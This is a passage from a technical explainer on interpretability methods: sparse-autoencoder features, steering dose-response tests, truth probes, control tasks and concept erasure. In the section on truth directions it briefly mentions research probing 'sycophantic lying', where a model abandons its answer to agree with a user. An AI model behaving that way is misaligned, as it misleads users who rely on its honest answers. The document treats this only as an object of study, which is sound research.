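| Uncertainty: "that big red bridge", which may or may not be the Golden Gate | 6 | 4 |
| A related concept: Alcatraz, at strength 12, whose direction half overlaps with w | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 4 |
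| Interference: three unrelated concepts that each overlap slightly with w | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 4 |

Many newer autoencoders add a step called TopK, which keeps only the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature's value then also depends on how strongly other features activate. With the same evidence for its concept, a feature can keep a value of 4 on one token but be set to 0 on another where k other features have larger values.

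### Specificity at low, medium and high activation

For each of four features with simple descriptions, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the description fitted about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). They then compared the ratings across activation levels.

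The descriptions fitted the strongest activations very well and weaker ones less well. At high values, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active almost only on references to the bridge. At lower values, it was also active on references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts, a loosely related subject because through-holes are a kind of passage.

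In 2023, an earlier Anthropic study found the same decline in a one-layer model. It used features for easily recognizable tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and calculated how much more likely those tokens were at each activation level.

Templeton and colleagues considered all four explanations in the table above and a fifth, that the researchers' description of the feature is slightly wrong and the error shows mainly at low activations. Their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero made features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This suggests that very weak activations carry little information, but it leaves open what medium activations show.

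Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found support for the fifth explanation. They had a language model describe over 500 features from example texts, then tested whether a second model could use each description to tell which texts activated the feature. For each feature, the test included ten texts from each tenth of its activation range and 100 texts on which it was inactive.

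Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples were more specific than those based on its whole range of activations, and better at ruling out texts that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. A medium activation can therefore look like a mistake because the researcher named the feature after its strongest examples. However, using the whole range sometimes produces a description too broad to be useful.

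### Reliable evidence in the highest activations

A concept can be weak at most tokens in a text but very strong at a few. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) stud­ies this with concept vectors, which are directions found from labelled examples. A token's score for a concept is the dot product of the token's vector and the concept vector.

Goldberg and colleagues compared scores at tokens that people had labelled as belonging to a concept with scores in texts or images without it. The two distributions overlapped heavily. Even in the layers that separated them best, only about 40% of the labelled tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the unlabelled ones. But most images that contained a concept had at least one token above that level. The researchers call the tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators.

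Judging by the highest-scoring token was also the best way to detect a concept. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this gave an F1 score of 0.83 on the COCO image dataset, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) On texts labelled for emotion, the scores were 0.45 and 0.35. For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5 to 10% of labelled tokens. A lower threshold admitted too many tokens from texts and images without the concept.

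Goldberg and colleagues attribute this pattern to attention heads that both read a concept direction and write to it. If two tokens' scores differ by Δ before such a head, then in a simplified model the difference afterwards is

Δ′ = (1 + λγV) Δ

where λ and γ measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept, and V is an average of the attention-weighted variance of the scores. Every gap grows, and when a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After many layers, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens and the relative differences disappear again, but real models seem to end before this happens.

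A medium score at one token is therefore weak evidence that a concept is present, and it helps to check whether another token in the same text scores much higher. But many of the weak scores may arise because people label whole phrases, and a word such as "the" in a joyful sentence need not carry any joy. Features from sparse autoencoders were an important exception, because detection with them worked about equally well whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of the labelled tokens.

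### Different concepts in different bands

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that an intermediate activation can indicate a distinct concept. They studied neurons (here, single coordinates of a layer's output vector) on texts sorted into categories such as sports and business. For each category, a neuron's values formed roughly a bell curve, and in the neurons that mattered most for a category, the curves of different categories had different centres.

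They assigned each category a band of values around its mean:

band = [μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and τ was 2.5, which covers almost 99% of a bell curve. To erase a category, they set a neuron to zero only when its value lay inside that category's band, and compared this with setting it to zero every time. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points. DBpedia is an encyclopedia dataset with 14 categories, and AG News has four.

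| Model and dataset | Target category, whole neuron | Other categories, whole neuron | Target category, band only | Other categories, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBpedia | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, zeroing one band removes the target category and leaves most of the others intact. In Llama, the others lose half to two thirds of their accuracy, so the bands overlap substantially. This is unsurprising given their width. If two categories have the same spread and their means are two standard deviations apart, the first category's band contains 69% of the second category's values. Zeroing a band also changes fewer activations than zeroing the whole neuron, which would reduce the side effects somewhat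 even if the bands had no relation to the categories.

Both studies reject the idea that a higher activation simply means more of one concept, but they disagree about medium activations. Goldberg and colleagues treat these as mostly noise and place the clearest examples of a concept at the highest activations. Haider and colleagues place them near the centre of the range of activations that corresponds to the concept. One Llama neuron, for example, had medium activations on technology articles about computer chips and higher activations on technology articles that were partly about business, such as one on subscription plans.

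The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. A concept vector is fitted to a single concept, so we have no reason to expect its middle range to represent another. A neuron isn't fitted to any particular concept and can take part in many. Features from sparse autoencoders fall between the two, and Haider and colleagues report that for these features, too, zeroing a band caused less collateral damage than zeroing the whole feature.

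Researchers could test which account fits a given feature by zeroing only its medium values. If those values are noise, little should change. If they represent a second concept, the model should get worse at that concept but not at the first.

### The dose-response test

To find out whether a medium value affects the output, researchers can set the feature to several values and record what the model does at each. Fixing a feature at a chosen value is called clamping, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same procedure as Templeton and colleagues. A dose-response test has four steps:

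1. Choose a behaviour with a continuous score, such as a logit difference, and several types of input.
2. Clamp the feature at values from zero to its natural maximum, and record the score at each value.
3. Check that the output is still coherent, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size.
4. Plot the scores separately for each type of input. Compare the slopes and the thresholds, meaning the values at which the behaviour appears.

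In an invented example, a feature for French has a natural maximum of 10 and a value of 5 on three prompts: a question that doesn't specify a language, the same question with an instruction to answer in English, and an English news article about France. The score is the logit of "Le" minus that of "The" as the next word.

| Prompt | Score at 0 | At 2.5 | At 5 | At 7.5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
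| Question | −3 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Question with instruction | −11 | −8.5 | −6 | −3.5 | −1 |
| News article | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

On the plain question, removing the feature lowers the probability of "Le" (as opposed to "The") from 88% to 5%. With the instruction, removing it lowers the probability only from 0.2% to almost zero, but the slope is the same, at one logit per unit. The model uses the feature in the same way on both prompts, but on the second the instruction outweighs it. On the news article the slope is zero, so the feature doesn't affect this choice.

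The threshold, where "Le" and "The" are equally likely, is 3 for the plain question. With the instruction, it would be 11 if the line continued, but a test that stops at 10 shows only that it is above 10. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) treats such cases as censored. It also reports that features whose directions lie close to many others reach a threshold at smaller doses than isolated features, because steering is never perfectly targeted. A low threshold may therefore reflect the feature's neighbours as much as its own role. Comparing one feature across types of input avoids this problem because its direction stays the same.

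Scores that researchers use to select features are a poor substitute for this test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered the features with the largest values of one such score, a coefficient, by a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect. Depending on the model, it had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of cases.

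### A feature for AI disclaimers

Templeton and colleagues mostly steered with feature values far beyond the natural range. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the bridge. Setting an addition feature to five times its maximum made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. These results show that a feature can influence the output, but they don't show what it does at half its usual strength.

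In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They provisionally labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They added different multiples of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient. Each column of the table covers 96 answers.

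| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Strengthening the feature to +500 removed the disclaimers, and the model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This should not happen if the feature simply produced disclaimers. Someone who tried only −1000 would have concluded that the label was correct.

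However, part of this change is damage. The standard check for very short answers and immediate repetition flagged no broken answers at +500, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 when nothing was added. The result also fails the criterion that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set in advance for a coherent switch between two behaviours. Screening the 50 top-ranked Qwen features revealed no further switch.

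A feature in Gemma-2-2B gives a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 units of its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Of these answers, 88.9% had no recycled phrases and a varied vocabulary.

For comparison, with a Qwen feature for humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose almost steadily, from 0% at −1000 to 50.0% with nothing added and 98.6% at +500. Another feature's curve rose and then fell to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the answers at that point were word loops or nonsense, so the fall is weak evidence of a switch.

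These doses are hard to relate to a medium activation. In this layer, the residual stream has an average length of about 1,577, so even a dose of 500 is a large change. Adding a fixed amount also differs from clamping, because the total still depends on how active the feature already was.

A flat curve can also be misleading if other features compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that subtracting 500 units of any one of three related Qwen features left intact the answers to everyday tasks, such as writing a recipe. When they suppressed all three at once, seven of 72 answers contained meaningless codes in place of content. This happened in six of 2,400 answers with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features.

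### Feature splitting and absorption

A feature can also seem partly active because of feature splitting, in which the autoencoder divides a general concept among several narrower features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A researcher who had studied only commas and labeled the comma feature "punctuation" would find it inactive on question marks, although the model may treat both as punctuation.

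In feature absorption, a general feature still exists but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Training penalizes the autoencoder for every active feature, so if "India" always implies "Asia", the autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by building Asia into the India feature. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), a feature for words that start with S might activate on most such words but fail on a few, apparently at random, because more specific features have absorbed them.

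Absorption can also be incomplete and leave a medium value. Suppose a word needs 10 units of the "starts with S" direction, and the feature for that particular word already supplies 6. The general feature then needs a value of only 4, though the model represents the first letter as strongly as ever. The remedy is to add up what all active features contribute along the direction:

total = Σ fᵢ (vᵢ · d)

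where d is the direction for the concept, for example from a probe. If the total stays at 10 while the general feature falls to 4, the autoencoder has divided the signal differently and nothing has changed in the model.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when a related merger becomes the cheaper solution. They use "absorption" for the opposite case, in which one general feature replaces several specific ones, such as "fruit" for apple, banana and pear. Let λ be the penalty for each active feature, k the number of specific concepts present, and α the size of what distinguishes each from the family. Using k specific features costs λk. One general feature costs only λ but loses the distinctions, an error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

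λ = α²k / (k − 1)

and above this penalty the general feature is cheaper. For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two concepts and about 0.31 with five. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 conditions. The same concept can thus get its own feature on one text and disappear into the family on another that mentions more of its relatives.

### Massive activations and feature importance

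Researchers often choose which features to study by ablating each one and ranking them by the damage. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the top of this ranking can consist largely of features that the autoencoder constructed arbitrarily. They trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features in one autoencoder had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

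The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions, often the first token. They can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run learns a different combination.

A two-dimensional example shows why ablation makes these features seem important. The large signal is (6, 0), and the autoencoder builds it from two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a value of 5. Their second coordinates cancel. Removing one feature leaves (3, −4), an error of 4 in a dimension where the original signal was zero. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100% of the ablation damage, so ablation had mostly measured the loss of this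 cancellation.

Massive activations can also hide other features. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features allowed to be active at an affected token represented the dominant direction. A concept's feature may be zero there because so few of the 64 places were left.

How a feature's value is replaced also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value at every token in GPT-2 with a random draw from its usual values, only 4.0% of the top 50 features recurred. When they replaced it only where the feature was already active, 83.0% recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

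The problem didn't affect the two Gemma-2 models, in which the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance. It also didn't affect autoencoders that penalize the size of feature values directly. In the other cases, training on activations without the dominant direction raised the share of top features that recurred, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing autoencoders, leaving features aligned with that direction out of the ranking helps. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the success rate of interventions on subject–verb agreement from 0% to 31.9%.

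These corrections change which features rank highest, but still only 44 to 68% of all the autoencoder's features recur when it is trained with another seed. If a feature is missing from a second autoencoder, the cause may therefore be the training run rather than a difference in the model.

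## What an intermediate probe score shows

A probe trained on one kind of input often gives middling scores on another. For a linear probe, the score is

score = w · h + b

where h is the model's activation, w is the direction that the probe has learned and b is a constant. The logistic function turns this score into a probability, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. That is the boundary between the probe's two answers.

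### Four ways to score near the boundary

In this invented example, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 separates true statements from false ones. On the original inputs, true statements have the activation (4, 0) and false ones (−4, 0), so the probe gives them a 98% and a 2% probability of being true. On the new inputs, true statements score only 1 on average in every row:

| What is different | True statements | False statements | Scores |
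|---|---|---|---|
| The direction is only partly aligned | (1, 4) | (−1, −4) | 1 and −1 |
| The average has shifted | (1, 0) | (−7, 0) | 1 and −7 |
| The activations are smaller | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| The inputs are a mixture | (4, 0) for a quarter, (0, 4) for the rest | (−4, 0) for a quarter, (0, −4) for the rest | 4 or 0, and −4 or 0 |

In the first row, the model separates true from false statements as widely as before, but mostly along a direction the probe ignores. In the second row, the gap between true and false statements is still 8, and moving the boundary to −3 would fix the probe. Such shifts are likely when researchers fit a probe as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) did in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by subtracting the average activation μ of the training inputs. This amounts to setting b = −w · μ, but new inputs may have a different average.

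Only the third row resembles graded use, and even then layer normalization may rescale the activation before it reaches later components. The fourth row resembles switching, which would show up in the scores for individual statements.

A probability of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the mechanism is active. A truth probe could give the same score to a recipe, which is neither true nor false. The probabilities also depend on how the researcher trained the probe. Doubling the probe's weights w and bias b turns a probability of 73% into 88% without moving the decision boundary or changing the model. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical truth probes largely kept working across writing styles and specialties, but their raw probabilities were severely miscalibrated.

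Most studies of truth probes therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change it. In the example, it is 1 in the first three rows and 0.72 in the last. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

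### Testing an old probe and training a new one

If a probe trained on inputs of kind A fails on kind B, the property may still be decodable on B. To find out, the researcher has to train a second probe on B. These invented AUROCs show the main patterns:

| Train on A, test on A | Train on A, test on B | Train on B, test on B | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | One direction works on both kinds of input. |
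| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.97 | The property is decodable on B, but along another direction. |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.57 | A linear probe can't decode the property on B at this layer. |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.97 | The direction from A separates B in reverse. |

Poulis and colleagues found approximate examples of the last three patterns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a new probe scored 0.82 on the five-city claims. Even a probe trained on three-operation arithmetic scored only 0.59 on that task when the prompt asked whether the result was correct.

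The reversal occurred on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who studied only one early layer could therefore have concluded that affirmative and negative statements have opposite truth directions.

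In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. Across ten models, the probes separated true from false statements less well as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Since a typo doesn't normally change whether a statement is true, this suggests that the separation weakens in the model's activations, and not just that the probe's boundary is badly placed.

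A lower score for a new probe can also mean that the inputs themselves contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for a quantity that depends on how much the studies' true effects differ. On new data, the probe's R², the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about those differences, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range from floor to ceiling, the probe's score was 0.78 on the original data and 0.82 on the new data,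 so the activations contained about as much of the available information as before. In language models the ceiling is usually unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which can make this share look too low.

### Evidence for and against a shared truth direction

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that the truth direction becomes more consistent as models become more capable. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. When they randomized the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on one topic scored 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

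Some transfer between datasets can't come from the wording. Garg trained a text classifier on two sets of number comparisons, using only short sequences of letters and words as features. Its accuracy on Spanish–English translations was 0.49, no better than chance, while published truth probes with the same training and test data reached 0.97. Within the number comparisons, the text classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects more than wording.

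Other studies found mostly separate directions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven question sets. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions about biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six sets did not work well on the seventh. These probes predict whether the model's own answer is correct, whereas Bao and colleagues trained theirs on statements written by someone else, so the two studies may partly concern different properties.

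*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95 on it, so the model's activations separate these lies from honest answers.

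A single probe trained on all domains together performed well on every domain, including sycophantic lying. This doesn't contradict Azizian and colleagues, because the joint probe was trained on examples from each domain it was tested on. When they trained a probe on all seven question sets, it also performed nearly as well as the specialized ones.

A joint probe can classify several domains correctly even if they share no truth direction. Suppose truth changes the activation only along the first coordinate in one domain, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and only along the second in another, from (0, −1) to (0, 1). A probe with w = (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly, although their truth directions are at right angles. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of their seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven sets, which fits this account.

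Ying and colleagues also used an iterative procedure that extracts general directions, removes them, and then looks for directions within each domain. The first general direction had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00 across the domains. After the removal, new probes still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others, which is good evidence for domain-specific directions. The general directions could still be sums of domain-specific ones, as the researchers note.

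If the general direction is a sum, the model may not use it as a unit. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction while it answered factual questions. The specific directions widened the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and testing only on factual questions favours directions from factual domains.

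### The angle between two probes

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions:

cos = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at a right angle. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of question sets, but above 0.7 for two sets of general-knowledge questions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no cosine above 0.31 between directions from three question sets in five models.

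A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence of separate directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the plain cosine weights them all equally. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, and the two probes are w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5). Their cosine is −24/26 = −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites. Yet their scores on inputs are almost identical, because the second coordinate hardly changes.

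Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance of the activations on the test inputs:

weighted cos = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

In the example, this gives 99.75/100.25 = 0.995. Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs, so we would expect a probe to transfer well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained on those inputs. The measure is useful for checking whether two directions differ in practice, but it can't predict transfer to inputs for which nobody has trained a probe.

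### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score on new inputs may also come from what the probe learned during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing which word has which tag. Then

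selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A small neural network had almost the same accuracy on the real task but a selectivity of only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Accuracy and selectivity can also move in opposite directions. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognize, which helps a probe that memorizes. A slightly lower probe score on new inputs could have a similar cause.

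*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, though the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective of the probes compared.

Current studies adapt the control to the other information a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B. With two kinds of input, shuffling the labels within each kind would similarly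 expose a probe that only distinguishes between the kinds.

### Erasing what the probe reads

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing the property and measuring how the model's behaviour changed:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove its direction from every activation, which for a single direction means replacing h with h − ((w · h)/(w · w)) w.
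3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activations, and compare its output with the original.

One study erased information about individual properties from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words in a sentence. Erasing basic parts of speech reduced its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Erasing where phrases begin left accuracy at about 94%, though a probe could decode this property with 85% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure.

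*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. It makes the covariance between the activation and the property's label zero while changing the activation as little as possible. No linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. For a property with two values, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes at most one direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a concept by steering is equivalent to this operation when the activations average zero and already vary equally in all directions.

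*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank the two groups after such an erasure. For example, if one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average 0, but the second group's member scores higher in two thirds of the pairs. An AUROC above 0.5 after erasure therefore doesn't necessarily mean the erasure failed.

Erasure can also show which kinds of input share a direction. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth with LEACE and trained new probes on the others. Each new probe still worked perfectly on its own domain, but transferred to only some of the other domains. Different groups of domains must therefore share different directions.

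### A property the model uses on only one kind of input

Suppose a researcher studies how a model chooses between "is" and "are". Inputs of kind A are single sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet". Inputs of kind B first give the complete sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are old", and then repeat its beginning. A probe at the last word reads whether the subject is plural. The numbers are invented:

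| Measurement | A: single sentence | B: repeated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Accuracy after erasing the subject's number | 54% | 98% |
| Accuracy after removing a random direction | 94% | 98% |

The probe gives both kinds of input the same score. Erasing the information it detects shows that the model needs that information in A but not in B, where it could copy "are" from the first sentence.

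The result in B could have explanations other than a switch to copying. Both mechanisms may raise the logit of "are", with copying strong enough to produce the right answer alone. In that case, the logit difference should shrink after the erasure even though accuracy hardly changes. Alternatively, if the researcher fitted the eraser only to A, it may have missed the relevant direction in B. A new probe trained on the erased activations from B would detect this.

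Later layers may also recover the property from other words. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues found a much weaker contrast of this kind. A probe identified where phrases end with 83% accuracy, whether the word BERT had to predict was visible or hidden. Erasing this information raised word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3% when the word was visible. When the word was hidden, erasure lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The procedure removed 22 directions in one setting and 52 in the other, and the researchers caution against comparing the two settings directly.

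### Damage to other information

Any change to an activation can disrupt the model, so the standard control for erasure is to remove the same number of random directions. For basic parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 61.9% after erasing the property and 89.7% after removing 264 random directions, so general damage explains only a small part of the loss. For grammatical relations between words, erasing 738 directions reduced accuracy to 7.1%, and removing 738 random ones reduced it to 12.3%, so most of that loss would have occurred whatever the directions encoded.

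A control that uses the same number of random directions usually changes the activation less than the probe's directions do, because activations vary along relatively few directions. A stricter control would use random changes that distort the activation by the same amount, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did when they suppressed features.

Comparison with random directions also can't show whether the erasure removed a second property correlated with the first, such as a word's position in a sentence when the erased property is its grammatical role. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to BERT as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. With parts of speech restored, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing that property was enough to account for the damage. With grammatical relations restored, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had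 removed other useful information too. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without any erasure.

According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer method called SPLINCE limits the damage in advance by preserving the covariance between the activation and the task label.

Even if erasing a property has no effect, the model may still use it in a form that linear methods miss. The instruction vectors that Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied are linearly separable but act non-linearly, so removing what a linear probe detects might not remove everything that later layers use.

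## Which controls tell the readings apart

Each test can tell some of the four readings apart but not others, so a diagnosis needs several tests, and their order matters. In the table, the circuit was found on type A inputs and gets an intermediate score on type B inputs. The first two tests need only that circuit. Transfer comes third because it requires new circuit searches, which can be slow. A single ACDC search in Pythia-1.4B took Bayat Makou and colleagues 13.9 hours.

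| Test | Graded use | Switching | Mixing | Measurement artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for each input | One peak. The model's own score is also lower on B. | Two groups of prompts, one high and one low. | One peak between 0 and 1. | Any shape. It changes with the formula or the corrupted prompts. |
| Noising beside denoising | Both effects shrink together. | Both are near zero on prompts that use the other mechanism. | Both are intermediate if the contributions add up. | The two disagree, or both change with the distance between the prompts. |
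| Transfer in both directions | Each circuit works on both types. | Each circuit falls short on the other type. | The circuit from the type with more mechanisms works on both, and the other falls short. | The shortfall disappears with repeated searches or a better search method. |
| Interchange between input types | The signal works on both types, but more weakly if it comes from B. | Swaps work only within a type. | The logit of the patched answer rises, but another answer may still win. | The result depends on the layer or direction patched. |
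| Joint ablation | Removing the mechanism removes the whole effect. | Each mechanism matters only on its own inputs. | Both matter on the same input, and their effects roughly add up. | Removing both does much more or much less damage than the sum. |
| Prompts with rival answers | The mechanism's answer wins by a smaller margin. | One answer wins on some prompts and the other on the rest. | The logits of both answers rise on the same prompt. | The mechanism's answer wins by its usual margin. |

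### What each test leaves open

As the histogram of recoveries showed, a single peak in the scores is compatible with every reading.

Comparing noising with denoising can reveal a second route to the answer. To tell whether that route contributes in every run, as in mixing, or is a backup that responds only to the intervention, the researcher has to measure what it contributes in a run without the intervention. The noising and denoising comparison can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can joint ablation, because removing two redundant mechanisms and removing a mechanism with its backup both do more damage than the separate effects suggest.

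Transfer in both directions is consistent with graded use, but also with switching if the search prompts contained both kinds of input. In the mixtures that Rai and colleagues tested, 88 to 99% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to at least one of the two dedicated circuits. Transfer in one direction could result from mixing, from a larger mechanism that contains a smaller one, or from a poor search.

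Interchange does little to distinguish the four readings in late layers, because the patch may carry an answer the model has already computed and would then succeed under any of them.

Prompts on which the mechanisms would give different answers are the best way to separate switching from mixing, and they sometimes make an intervention unnecessary. To find out whether Pythia-160M could also copy backwards, Bayat Makou and colleagues moved the target word in front of the repeated sequence. Copying backwards would produce the target, and copying forwards would produce the word after the sequence. The model never produced the target, and it produced the word after the sequence on 94.2% of the prompts. These prompts can't separate mechanisms that always give the same answer, and rewriting a prompt until the answers differ may change which mechanism the model uses.

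### Negative controls

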